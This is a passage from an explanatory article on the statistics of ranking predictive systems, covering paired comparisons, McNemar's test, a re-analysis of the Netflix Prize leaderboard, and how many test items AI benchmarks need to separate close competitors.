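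A second simulation also suggests that the systems differed by 10% in Δ rather than in RMSE. With 1,000 ratings, Jasberg and Sizov could rank even extremely good systems (Δ below 0.5) if the ratings had little noise, but only mediocre ones (Δ around 2) if the ratings were very noisy. A 10% difference in Δ would put these thresholds at about 0.4 and 1.9. With a 10% difference in RMSE, the probability of a misordering would be below 0.1% for every possible pair. The result for 100 ratings is less clear, because the reported threshold of 3.2 lies between the values expected for a difference in Δ (about 3.5) and in RMSE (about 2.8).

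In *Assessment of Prediction Techniques*, Jasberg and Sizov adjusted the systems until their RMSEs differed by a chosen percentage. They used the trailer experiment, which has at most 335 person-trailer pairs. With this data, they could detect a 10% difference only if both systems' predictions were far from the best possible, but they could always detect a 20% difference. This is roughly what one would expect if detecting a 10% difference takes a few hundred ratings.

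### Can a large enough test separate any two systems?

Jasberg and Sizov write that "even with big data we cannot completely get rid of this problem" of misordering, because each additional rating improves precision less than the one before. They suggest that the probability of a misordering approaches a final curve as the data grow.

Their own formulas contradict this. Both variances shrink in proportion to 1/n, while the gap between the true scores stays the same. The gap measured in standard errors therefore grows with √n, and the probability of a misordering approaches zero. The only exception in their simulation is at Δ = 0, where a 10% difference equals zero, so the two systems are identical and the probability stays at 50% for a test of any size.

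Misorderings can become rare very quickly as a test set grows, even though each extra item adds less precision than the last. *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits* (2015) considers the general problem of finding the option with the highest average. Unless the data have heavy tails, the probability of choosing the wrong option falls exponentially with the number of samples, although the averages themselves converge only at the rate 1/√n. For the predictors with RMSEs of 0.90 and 0.95 and normal errors, every 1,500 or so additional items make a misordering about ten times less likely.

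A ranking of many systems improves more slowly because some of them are almost equally good. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 data tables, treats its tables as a sample from a larger population, so n here counts tables rather than test items. It estimates how closely its ranking of machine-learning methods matches the true one. In theory, the most closely matched pair determines how fast the last errors disappear. The estimated share of wrongly ordered pairs is 6.9% with 27 tables, 4.9% with 54 and 3.5% with 108. Each doubling of the number of tables divides this share by only about 1.4, the same factor as for a standard error. Adding tables quickly settles the order of clearly different methods, but some pairs remain undecided, and these are fewer and more closely matched as the number of tables grows.

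The probability of a misordering can also stay high if the gaps between systems shrink as test sets grow. The probability is about 4% for a gap of 0.05 stars on 1,000 items, and also for a gap of 0.016 stars on 10,000 items. Competition tends to make the gaps at the top of a leaderboard small. In the Netflix Prize, the leading teams finished within a fraction of a percent of each other.

SWE-bench Verified tests AI models on 500 software engineering tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) found in *SOTA or Luck?* that the top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 percentage points. If two models had true accuracies of 79.2% and 78.4% and each took its own random test of 500 such tasks, the worse one would score higher about 38% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 14,000 tasks per model, so the benchmark's developers would have to write 28 times as many tasks.

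Jasberg and Sizov propose changing the metric instead. Their "significant RMSE" counts only ratings that fall outside an interval around the prediction containing 95% of the rater's distribution, so it ignores ratings that the rater's own inconsistency could explain. In simulations in *Assessment of Prediction Techniques*, they could distinguish a system from the best possible one after distorting its predictions by 10%. With ordinary RMSE, the distortion had to exceed 20%.

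That comparison favors the new metric, because the simulation kept drawing ratings until it had enough outside the interval. In a real test, only about one rating in 20 would fall outside, so about 50 of every 1,000 ratings would count toward the score. Testers would also need to know each rater's distribution. Jasberg and Sizov estimate that people would have to rate the same item at least 1,000 times to determine the distribution of RMSE accurately.

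## How much does it help to score both systems on the same examples?

Scoring two systems on the same examples usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their scores, especially when the systems make similar mistakes. For typical pairs of language models, it roughly halves the variance of the difference, the same reduction as doubling the test set.

The misordering formula adds up the two systems' variances, which is correct if each system has its own random test set. On a shared test set, an unlucky draw of hard items makes both scores worse, and this shared effect cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other:

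Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

A and B are the two systems' scores on one item, and Cov(A, B) is their covariance, which is positive if the systems tend to do well on the same items. A positive covariance reduces the variance of A − B, and a paired comparison uses this smaller variance. The tester doesn't need to calculate the covariance, because subtracting the scores item by item and computing the standard error of the mean of the n differences gives the same result.

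If the two systems have equal variances and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Miller works through this case but makes an arithmetic error and gets a reduction of only one third. In his example, each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so the paired variance is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, which is half of the unpaired variance of 1/6.

The six-film example is too small to show the benefit clearly. Using the same five films for both predictors lowers the standard error of the difference from 0.118 to 0.104, but the probability of a misordering rises from 25% to 33%. This is because only six tests are possible, and the worse predictor happens to do better on two of them.

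### The standard error of a difference in RMSE

For RMSE, the tester compares squared errors. If e_A and e_B are the two systems' errors on the same item, the difference is

e_A² − e_B² = (e_A − e_B)(e_A + e_B)

The first factor is the difference between the two predictions, because the reference value cancels. In the six-film example, both predictors gave film 4 a rating of 3.5, so the first factor is zero. The film counts toward both RMSEs but has no effect on the difference between the predictors' squared errors. On film 6, A was 1.5 stars too high and B was 1.0 too high, so their squared errors differ by 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25.

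Let r be the root mean square difference between the two systems' predictions, which is the RMSE that A would get if B's predictions were the reference values. The derivation makes two assumptions:

- The systems have similar RMSEs. The differences in squared error then average close to zero, so their variance is close to their average square.
- The two factors are roughly independent, meaning that the systems do not disagree more on items where both are far off. The average square of the product is then the product of the two average squares.

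The average of (e_A − e_B)² is r². If r is small compared with the RMSE, e_A and e_B are nearly equal, so the average of (e_A + e_B)² is about 4 × RMSE². The differences in squared error therefore have a standard deviation of about 2r × RMSE, and the difference in MSE has a standard error of 2r × RMSE/√n. To convert a difference in MSE into a difference in RMSE, divide it by the sum of the two RMSEs, or about 2 × RMSE:

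SE(RMSE_A − RMSE_B) ≈ r/√n

With normal errors and separate test sets, the standard error of the difference would be about RMSE/√n. Pairing therefore multiplies it by about r/RMSE. The table shows the effect for two systems with true RMSEs of 0.90 and 0.91 stars. The last column gives the number of separate items each system would need for the same precision.

| Test with 1,000 items | Standard error of the difference | Misordering | Equivalent separate items |
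|---|---|---|---|
| Separate items | 0.029 | 36% | 1,000 |
| Same items, r = 0.4 | 0.013 | 21% | 5,100 |
| Same items, r = 0.2 | 0.0063 | 5.7% | 20,000 |
| Same items, r = 0.1 | 0.0032 | 0.08% | 82,000 |

When all the teams predict the same ratings, as in the Netflix Prize, the uncertainty in a team's lead therefore depends mainly on how much the teams' predictions differ, rather than on how large their errors are.

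The approximation overstates the standard error when the systems have little in common, by 41% if their errors are normal and unrelated. It understates the standard error if the systems disagree most on the items that both predict badly, which can easily happen when errors have heavy tails. A tester who has the individual errors can avoid both problems by calculating the standard error as the standard deviation of the n differences in squared error, divided by √n × (RMSE_A + RMSE_B). Williams describes the matching significance test, the paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error.

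### Most of the label noise cancels

Williams also shows that comparing the systems on the same examples removes some of the noise in the reference values. Let y be the viewer's rating and μ, as before, that viewer's mean rating. Both systems' squared errors contain the term (y − μ)², so it cancels in the difference. If f_A and f_B are the two predictions, the only noise left is 2(f_B − f_A)(y − μ), which is small if the predictions are close.

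Scoring both systems on the same ratings greatly reduces the number of ratings needed in Jasberg and Sizov's setting, where only the ratings vary between tests. For example, one system's predictions might be 0.5 stars from the mean rating and another's 0.45 stars. If each system is scored on its own round of ratings, it takes about 29,000 ratings to reduce the probability of ranking them in the wrong order to 5%. If both are scored on the same ratings, about 25 are enough when the systems err in the same direction, because their predictions are then only 0.05 stars apart. When they err in opposite directions, their predictions are 0.95 stars apart and the test requires about 8,700 ratings.

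### Accuracy and McNemar's test

For accuracy, each item has one of four outcomes. Suppose system A gets 800 of 1,000 items right and system B gets 770 right:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 740 | 60 |
| A wrong | 30 | 170 |

The systems have the same result on 910 items, which give no information about which system is better. The other 90 are discordant, meaning that exactly one system is right, so the discordance rate is 9%. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is

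SE = √[ (discordance rate − difference²) / n ]

When the two accuracies are close, the standard error of the paired difference is nearly √(discordance rate/n). In the example it is 0.94 percentage points, so A's lead of 3 points is 3.2 standard errors. If the same scores came from separate tests of 1,000 items each, the standard error would be 1.84 points, and the lead would not be significant (p = 0.10).

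The usual significance test for such data, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the discordant items. If the systems are equally accurate, each discordant item is equally likely to favor either one, like a coin flip. In 90 flips of a fair coin, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 occurs about 0.2% of the time.

Williams gives an approximate formula that avoids the coin-flip calculation. If b and c are the two discordant counts, the statistic is

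(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here the statistic equals 29²/90, or 9.3, and any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The approximation is less reliable for small counts. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the test to compare methods for detecting AI-written text, and switches to the exact coin-flip calculation when fewer than 25 items are discordant.

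Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, point out that this test's ability to detect a difference depends on how often the systems agree. The next table keeps the scores at 800 and 770 but changes the overlap.

| Only A right | Only B right | Discordance rate | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 3% | 0.54 points | 0.000000002 |
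| 60 | 30 | 9% | 0.94 points | 0.002 |
| 184 | 154 | 34% | 1.84 points | 0.11 |

In the first row, A solves everything that B solves and 30 more items. In the last row, the systems' successes are unrelated, so pairing doesn't help. The same two leaderboard scores can therefore be overwhelming evidence that A is better or hardly any evidence, depending on how much the systems' successes overlap.

### How much real systems have in common

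Wang measured paired noise for more than 100,000 pairs of language models on many tests. On most tests, the variance of the difference between two models was close to the variance of one model alone:

Var(A − B) ≈ Var(A) = p(1 − p)

where p is the model's accuracy. Separate test sets would give about 2p(1 − p), so pairing cuts the variance by about half and the standard error by about 29%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model with 50% accuracy needs a lead of about 11 points for significance in an unpaired comparison and about 8 points in a paired one.

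A simple statistical model explains this pattern. Suppose that on each question, both models have the same probability u of answering correctly, and that they answer independently. They then disagree on the question with probability 2u(1 − u). Wang found that the values of u across a test roughly follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, in which many questions are either very easy or very hard. The average of 2u(1 − u) over this distribution is exactly p(1 − p).

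One exception to the rule is that models scoring close to random guessing on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU have almost as much paired noise as unrelated systems. Wang studied only tests that mark answers right or wrong and did not adjust for related questions.

Systems at the top of a leaderboard can be much more alike than Wang's rule suggests. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. Each entry solved 396 tasks, including 18 that the other did not. Both solved the other 378, and neither solved 86. They therefore differed on 36 tasks, a discordance rate of 7.2%, while the rule would predict about 16%. The standard error of the difference in their scores is 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 if the entries had taken separate tests.

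Scoring both systems on the same examples reduces misorderings, but not by enough to make small leads reliable. For true accuracies of 79.2% and 78.4%, the probability of a misordering is 38% when each system is tested on a separate set of 500 tasks. When both are tested on the same 500 tasks, and exactly one system is correct on 7.2% of tasks, the probability is still 25%.

Pairing can also make almost no difference. Williams reports how well a graph neural network and a large language model could tell a naturally occurring sentence that mixes two languages from an altered version of it. On 1,000 Danish–English items, the network got 787 right and the language model 748. Both were right on 589 items, which is the number expected if their successes were unrelated, so the paired and unpaired standard errors are both 1.9 points. For ten other language pairs, pairing changes the variance by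 less than 10% in either direction. Where it increases the variance, the systems tended to succeed on different items, and an unpaired calculation would slightly understate the uncertainty.

Paired comparisons can separate more of the systems on a leaderboard. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested whether 21 models gave consistent probabilities, for example whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation added up to one. Feng used a paired bootstrap, which scores every model on the same resampled test cases to get an interval for each difference between models. This separated 172 of the 210 pairs of models, compared with 153 when Feng checked whether the models' individual 95% intervals overlapped. The top two models' individual intervals overlapped, but the paired interval for the leader's 2.7-point lead was entirely above zero, from 0.7 to 4.8 points.

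The overlap rule is stricter than a proper unpaired test, so some of the 19 additional pairs may not be due to pairing. Feng also accounted for clusters of related questions by resampling whole cases. Testers who use formulas can make the same adjustment by applying Miller's clustered standard error to the per-item differences.

### Many leaderboards publish only averages

A paired comparison requires each system's result on each item, not just its average score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers rarely share these results and routinely discard them after computing the averages. The public repositories HELM and Open LLM are among the exceptions. The paper also introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million individual responses from 444 models. Even leaderboards that publish item-level results can have gaps. Liu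 and colleagues had to exclude 10 of the 22 submissions to SWE-bench Multimodal because those submissions gave only the number of solved tasks.

Without item-level results, a reader can only put limits on the discordance rate. If two systems score 80% and 77%, the rate must be between 3% and 43%, so the standard error of the difference on 1,000 items could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.1 points. For language models, Wang's rule gives a reasonable guess of 1.3 points. That would make the 3-point lead significant, but the guess could be badly wrong for a particular pair.

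### One error bar per system is not enough

Publishing an error bar for each system does not solve the problem, because the uncertainty in a difference depends on which two systems are compared. Suppose a leaderboard lists two versions each of two models, and the standard error of the difference is 0.5 points between versions of the same model and 1.5 points between different models. Readers normally add the squares of two error bars to get the squared standard error of the difference. For two versions of the same model, the squares would have to add up to 0.25, which makes 0.5 for all four systems. For two different models, they would have to add up to 2.25, which makes 4.5 for all four. No set of four error bars can satisfy both conditions.

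Wang makes the same objection to leaderboards such as Arena, which combine a model's comparisons with all the others into one interval and so lose the information specific to each pair. A leaderboard can instead publish a standard error for every pair, although 21 systems require 210 of them. Miller recommends that technical reports include the differences between models, their paired standard errors and the correlations between scores. If the item-level results are public, anyone can calculate these numbers later, even for systems that different developers tested.

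## Was the order of the Netflix Prize leaderboard a matter of chance?

Chance could easily have decided the order of the top two teams, which finished 0.00001 stars apart, and the order of places 9 to 12. Most of the other gaps near the top are several times larger than the noise, although a published re-analysis gives some of them more than a 20% probability of error.

### The contest and its final day

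In October 2006 Netflix, then a film-rental company, offered $1 million for a system that could predict its customers' film ratings with an RMSE at least 10% lower than that of its own system, Cinematch. According to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012), contestants could train their systems on about 100 million ratings, which 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films, and had to predict another 2,817,131 ratings that Netflix kept secret.

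Netflix had split the secret ratings at random into a quiz set of 1,408,342 and a test set of 1,408,789, without revealing which ratings were in which set. The public leaderboard showed only the quiz scores, but the test scores decided the prize, so teams could not tune their systems to the test set. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the test set, which made the target 0.8572.

Sill (2010), a member of the team that narrowly lost, recounts the end of the contest in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*. On June 26, 2009, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of leading teams, passed the target on the quiz set with a score of 0.8558. The rules then gave everyone one more month. Many rivals merged into a team called The Ensemble, which took the lead with 0.8554 on the day before the deadline. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos matched that score with 20 minutes left, and The Ensemble then submitted a last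 entry that scored 0.8553.

The order reversed on the test set, where BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos had an RMSE of 0.856704 and The Ensemble had 0.856714. The rules required rounding scores to four decimals, so the two teams tied at 0.8567. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the prize because it had submitted its entry 20 minutes earlier.

The winner's squared errors added up to about 1.03 million, only 24 less than The Ensemble's. Suppose that for some of the ratings, The Ensemble's prediction was 0.1 stars higher than the winner's. If about 30 of those ratings had been five stars instead of one, the two teams would have changed places.

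### A re-analysis with high probabilities of error

Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize*, asked how often teams would change places if the same customers rated the same films again. Netflix had not measured how consistently its customers rated films, so Jasberg and Sizov assumed various levels of noise. They took these from the experiment with film trailers, from standard probability distributions, and from the smallest and largest values possible on a five-star scale. They report that every approach gave the same uncertainty, 0.0006, for each team's RMSE. They then applied the misordering formula for independent scores to every pair of teams in the top 12.

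The table shows their results for neighboring places. The score gaps are calculated backward from their probabilities. Adding these gaps to the third team's published score of 0.8582 gives 0.8624 for the twelfth team, which matches its published score.

| Places | Gap in RMSE | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | none at four decimals | 50% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.0015 | 4% |
| 3 and 4 | 0.0006 | 24% |
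| 4 and 5 | 0.0003 | 36% |
| 5 and 6 | 0.0003 | 36% |
| 6 and 7 | 0.0007 | 20% |
| 7 and 8 | 0.0011 | 10% |
| 8 and 9 | 0.0010 | 12% |
| 9 and 10 | 0.0001 | 45% |
| 10 and 11 | none at four decimals | 50% |
| 11 and 12 | 0.0001 | 45% |

The probability is 41% for places 9 and 12, which are 0.0002 apart. Jasberg and Sizov conclude that the third and fourth teams would swap places in one in four repeated evaluations, and that a place in the top ten might be due to chance.

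In *Assessment of Prediction Techniques*, Jasberg and Sizov suggest that the winner may not be distinguishable even from Cinematch. If Cinematch was already close to the best possible system, they write, choosing the winner over it had up to a 30% chance of being wrong. But this figure comes from the trailer experiment, and the Netflix test set was about 4,000 times as large. The winner's RMSE was 0.0958 lower than Cinematch's. With an uncertainty of 0.0006 for each score, that lead is more than 100 standard errors, even if the scores are independent.

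### Checking the uncertainty of 0.0006

Jasberg and Sizov call 0.0006 a variance, but they use it as a standard deviation in their table. If it were the variance, each score would have a standard deviation of 0.024, and every probability in the table would lie between 43% and 50%. Using 0.0006 as the standard deviation reproduces their results, so only the label is wrong.

Jasberg and Sizov also use all 2.8 million secret ratings, although only the 1.4 million in the test set counted toward the prize. If the errors are normal, the standard error of an RMSE of 0.8567 is 0.00036 on all the secret ratings and 0.00051 on the test set. Their figure is therefore too high for the number of ratings they used, but roughly right for the test set. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), members of the winning team, report a matching result from during the contest in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand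 Prize*. They estimated that the difference between their quiz and test scores had a standard deviation of about 0.0007, which corresponds to 0.0005 for each score.

The assumed noise levels may explain why the uncertainty is too high. In *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error*, Jasberg and Sizov allowed the variance of a rating to be as high as 3.86. If every Netflix rating had been that noisy, no system could have had an expected RMSE below 1.96. The leading teams had RMSEs of about 0.86, so the average variance of the ratings cannot have been much above 0.73. If all ratings are equally noisy, the formula then gives an uncertainty of at most 0.00036 for 2.8 million ratings.

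Even with this much data, the amount of noise in each rating still affects the uncertainty, although Jasberg and Sizov claim it no longer does. By their own formula, a variance of 0.16, the lowest value in the simulations, gives an uncertainty of 0.00022 instead of 0.00036. A larger dataset reduces both uncertainties by the same factor.

### The scores were not independent

The most serious problem is that Jasberg and Sizov treat the teams' scores as independent, although all the teams predicted the same ratings. The quiz and test scores show how strongly the teams' scores were correlated with one another.

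| System | Quiz RMSE | Test RMSE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | 0.9525 | 0.0011 |
| BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 0.8554 | 0.8567 | 0.0013 |
| The Ensemble | 0.8553 | 0.8567 | 0.0014 |

All three systems had higher error on the test set than on the quiz set. Tuning to the quiz scores may explain part of the increase for the two teams, but not for Cinematch, whose scores date from the start of the contest. The test ratings were probably a little harder to predict. Assuming normally distributed errors, the increase for Cinematch is 1.4 standard errors, which is unremarkable for a random split.

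Each increase is about twice the gap between third and fourth place. Yet the gap between the two leading teams changed by only about 0.0001 between the quiz set and the test set. If the scores had been independent, with an uncertainty of 0.0006 each, the change in the gap would have had a standard deviation of 0.0012. The winner's improvement over Cinematch was similarly stable, at 10.09% on the quiz set and 10.06% on the test set.

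For two systems scored on the same n ratings, the standard error of the difference in RMSE is about r/√n, where r is the root mean square difference between their predictions. The next table gives each gap in RMSE as a multiple of this standard error, with n = 1,408,789 test ratings.

| Gap in RMSE | Places | r = 0.05 stars | r = 0.1 stars | r = 0.2 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1 and 2 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
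| 0.0001 | 9 and 10; 11 and 12 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.0003 | 4 and 5; 5 and 6 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.0006 | 3 and 4 | 14 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.0007 | 6 and 7 | 17 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| 0.0010 | 8 and 9 | 24 | 12 | 5.9 |
| 0.0011 | 7 and 8 | 26 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 0.0015 | 2 and 3 | 36 | 18 | 8.9 |

Even if r is 0.2 stars, the probability of error for third and fourth place falls from 24% to about 0.02%. These standard errors also include variation from the choice of customers and films, which Jasberg and Sizov hold fixed. If only the ratings vary and all are equally noisy, the standard error is r/√n times the ratio of the rating noise's standard deviation to the RMSE. That ratio is at most about 1, so each gap would span at least as many standard errors as it does in the table.

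### How different were the teams' predictions?

Netflix did not publish the teams' predictions, but the scores of merged teams put a limit on r. If two systems' predictions are averaged with equal weight, the MSE of the blend is

MSE(blend) = [MSE(A) + MSE(B)]/2 − r²/4

Averaging helps only to the extent that the predictions differ. For two equally good systems, the formula becomes r² = 4 × [MSE − MSE(blend)].

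BellKor in BigChaos and Pragmatic Theory were tied at 0.8596 on the quiz set before they merged into BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, whose first score was 0.8558. If that first entry had been a simple average of the two tied entries, r would have been 0.16 stars. But the merged team combined its models in more elaborate ways, and Sill reports that the two teams were still making small improvements before they merged. A simple average of the tied entries would probably have scored worse than 0.8558, so r was probably below 0.16.

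The same method works for third and fourth place. The Grand Prize Team came third with a test score of 0.8582, and the team Opera Solutions and Vandelay United came fourth with 0.8588. These two teams merged into The Ensemble, which scored 0.8567. If The Ensemble did at least as well as a simple average of the two entries, r was at most 0.11 stars, and the gap between third and fourth place was at least 6.4 standard errors.

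The gap of 0.00001 between the top two teams would equal one standard error only if r were as small as 0.012 stars. Averaging their entries would then have improved the RMSE by only 0.00002. The two teams are unlikely to have agreed so closely, because each had blended hundreds or thousands of models and earlier mergers had produced gains of 0.0015 or more. If r was 0.1 stars and the true gap was 0.00001, the worse team would win 45% of the time.

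### Ratings by the same customer

The formula r/√n assumes that the ratings are independent, but most customers contributed more than one. Koren (2009) explains in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* that Netflix set aside each customer's last nine ratings and divided them at random among the quiz set, the test set and a third set that it released with the answers. The test set therefore contains about three ratings per customer. If one team understood a customer's taste better than another team, it probably had an advantage on all of that customer's ratings.

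The effect is limited because each customer has so few test ratings. If the difference between two teams' squared errors has a correlation of 0.1 within each customer's ratings, the standard error rises by about 13%. Even a perfect correlation would not quite double it. The effect is slightly larger than it would be for equal clusters because the random split gave some customers more than three test ratings. The gap between third and fourth place would still be more than three standard errors.

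Films are a bigger problem because some of them have many ratings. Feuerverger and colleagues found that the 100 most-rated films account for over 14% of the training data. If the test set has a similar distribution, these films average about 2,000 test ratings each. For a cluster of that size, a correlation of only 0.001 triples the variance.

Whether this matters depends on what the ranking is for. Netflix wanted to predict more ratings of films already in its catalog. For that purpose the films are fixed, and a team's advantage on a popular film is part of its true score. A claim that the team would also do better on different films would need a larger standard error, and calculating that error would require the teams' individual predictions.

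### Which places were settled

For the films in the contest, the test set reliably separated the top two teams from the third, and the third from the fourth. The order of places 6 to 9 is also well supported, because each team led the next by at least 0.0007. If r was 0.16 stars, the smallest of these leads is about five standard errors, and it would be more than two even if every customer's ratings were perfectly correlated.

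Places 4 to 6 are less certain. The fourth team led the sixth by 0.0006, which is 4.5 standard errors at an r of 0.16 stars, but the fifth team was only 0.0003 from each of them, or 2.2 standard errors. Rounding can also shift each published score by up to 0.00005, so two test scores that appear 0.0003 apart could have differed by anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.0004 before rounding.

The tenth and eleventh teams had the same score to four decimals, and the ninth and twelfth were only 0.0002 apart, so the order of places 9 to 12 remains uncertain. Jasberg and Sizov's conclusion about the top ten is therefore correct, even though they overestimated most of the other probabilities.

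First place was also undecided. If r was 0.1 stars, the standard error of the gap was 0.00008, close to the 0.0001 to which the rules rounded scores. The teams therefore tied under the rules when the data could not show which team was better, but this was partly luck. Scores of 0.85674 and 0.85676 would have rounded to 0.8567 and 0.8568, producing an outright winner from a gap of only 0.00002.

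## How many test examples are needed to separate two systems?

A test needs more examples when the gap between two systems is small or the systems often disagree about individual items. Detecting a 1% difference in RMSE can take fewer than 1,000 film ratings or nearly 80,000, depending on how similar the two systems' predictions are.

### From the gap to the number of items

Let d be the difference between two systems' scores on one item, and let δ be the true gap, the average of d over the whole population of items. If both systems answer the same n items, the standard error of the observed gap is √(Var(d)/n).

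A tester calls the observed gap significant at the 5% level if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap will miss that threshold in half of all tests, because it is equally likely to land above or below the true value. For the observed gap to pass the threshold in 80% of tests, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. The two distances add up to 2.80 standard errors:

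δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × √(Var(d)/n)

Here z_α/2 is 1.96 for a significance level of 5%, and z_β is 0.84 for a power of 80%. Solving for n gives the sample-size formula:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × Var(d) / δ²

With the usual values, the first factor is 7.85. Miller suggests the second formula for people writing a new test and the first for people who have to use an existing one. For an existing test, δ is the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true difference the test detects with the stated power.

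An observed gap can be significant even if it is smaller than the minimum detectable difference. For example, an observed lead of two standard errors is significant, although the minimum detectable difference is 2.80 standard errors. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, points out that a test can still find smaller differences but misses them more often. If the true gap is half the minimum detectable difference, about 29% of tests produce a significant result.

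### Three goals and their sizes

The factor of 7.85 applies to a tester who wants a significant result. Someone who only has to choose one of two systems needs fewer examples. The test puts the systems in the right order with 95% probability when the true gap is 1.645 standard errors, so the factor is 1.645², or 2.71. Showing that two systems are equally good, within a chosen margin, requires a factor of 8.56, with the margin in place of δ.

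Suppose two rating predictors have RMSEs of about 0.90 stars, and one is better by 0.009 stars, or 1%. If their errors are normally distributed, the standard error of the difference in RMSE is about 0.90/√n on separate test sets and r/√n on a shared one, where r is the root mean square difference between their predictions. With separate test sets, an 80% chance of a significant result therefore requires 7.85 × (0.90/0.009)², or 78,500 items per system.

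| Goal | Factor | Separate items, per system | Same items, r = 0.3 | Same items, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order with 95% probability | 2.71 | 27,100 | 3,000 | 330 |
| Significant difference with 80% power | 7.85 | 78,500 | 8,700 | 970 |
| Equality within 0.009 stars with 80% power | 8.56 | 85,600 | 9,500 | 1,060 |

The last row assumes that the true difference is zero. Heavy-tailed errors increase all these numbers. With a kurtosis of 30, for example, the 78,500 separate items become about 1.1 million. The Netflix Prize test set was large enough to detect much smaller gaps. With 1.4 million shared ratings and an r of 0.1 stars, its minimum detectable difference was about 0.0002 stars.

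Researchers define a detectable difference differently. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how the ranking of six methods changes with the training data. They call a gap detectable if a new experiment would give the right order 80% of the time, which requires a gap of only 0.84 standard errors. The usual definition requires 2.80 standard errors, enough to find the gap significant with 80% power. For the same gap, a test that only just meets their standard would need 11 times as many items to meet the usual one.

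### A leaderboard with 322 items

For two systems with similar accuracies, Var(d) is close to the discordance rate, so the minimum detectable difference is about 2.80 × √(discordance rate/n).

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *PolyRoute*, apply this to a benchmark they built from 322 customer-support messages in 12 languages. Each system has to send a message to the billing department, the technical department or neither. Their leaderboard has 13 systems, and they use a stricter significance level of 1%, which raises 2.80 to 3.42. The five best fine-tuned systems (models that received extra training on this task) disagree with one another on 3.6% of the messages on average. The minimum detectable difference is therefore

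3.42 × √(0.036/322) = 0.036, or 3.6 points

The largest gap among these five systems is 2.8 points, which is below the detectable difference of 3.6 points, so the benchmark cannot reliably rank them. The discordance rate is also 3.6%, and two systems that disagree on 3.6% of the items can differ by 3.6 points only if every disagreement favors the same system. On 322 messages, that rate gives about 12 disagreements, and an exact McNemar test on 12 disagreements is significant at the 1% level only if they split at least 11 to 1. Detecting a one-point gap at this discordance rate would take about 4,200 messages.

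Systems that work differently disagree more often, so the benchmark needs a larger gap to separate them. The best fine-tuned model scored 96.6%, and a simple model based on word and letter counts scored 91.9%. The 4.7-point difference has a p-value of 0.014, so it is not significant at the 1% level. The scores and p-value imply that the two systems disagreed on 33 messages, 24 of them in the fine-tuned model's favor. At that discordance rate, about 10%, the minimum detectable difference is 6.1 points. For a single language, with about 26 messages and a discordance rate of 25%, it is 34 points, so Khan and Kumar K S do not rank systems by language.

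### Planning a new test

Miller calculates how many questions a test needs to detect a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% power. With a variance of 1/9, the formula gives 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03², or 969 questions, and he concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. The variance of 1/9 comes from the arithmetic error in his paired-comparison example. The correct value is 1/12, which gives 727 questions.

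Even so, 1,000 questions are too few for many tests. Miller's example assumes that each question can score anywhere between 0 and 1, with no randomness in the model's answers. Most tests mark answers as right or wrong, which makes the per-item differences much more variable. By Wang's rule for typical pairs of language models, Var(d) is about p(1 − p). At an accuracy of 50%, detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 2,200 questions. Asking each question several times can lower that number. Related questions raise it, and about nine times as many questions would be needed if the score differences were as strongly clustered as the scores on the reading test DROP.

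Planning is difficult mainly because nobody knows the discordance rate before the test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends estimating the required sample size from a pilot and adding a margin, since the pilot's estimate is also uncertain. The margin may have to be large. If two systems disagree on 9 of 100 pilot items, the 95% interval for the discordance rate is about 5% to 16%, so the required number of items is uncertain by a factor of more than three.

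*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether language models treat comparable requests fairly, raised its planned number of request pairs from 30 to 50 after a calculation of this kind showed that 30 could reveal only flagrant cases of one-sided refusal. Even 50 pairs is a small test. If three quarters of the discordant pairs (those in which the model refuses only one request) go in one direction, the test needs about 30 discordant pairs for 80% power, or 60% of the 50. With only nine discordant pairs, the true split would have to be about 91% to 9% for the same power.

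### Why better systems need larger tests

Halving the gap quadruples the number of items needed, because n is inversely proportional to δ². As systems approach a perfect score, the variance falls, because systems that are nearly always right can rarely disagree. This reduces the number of items needed, but the gaps also shrink, which increases it.

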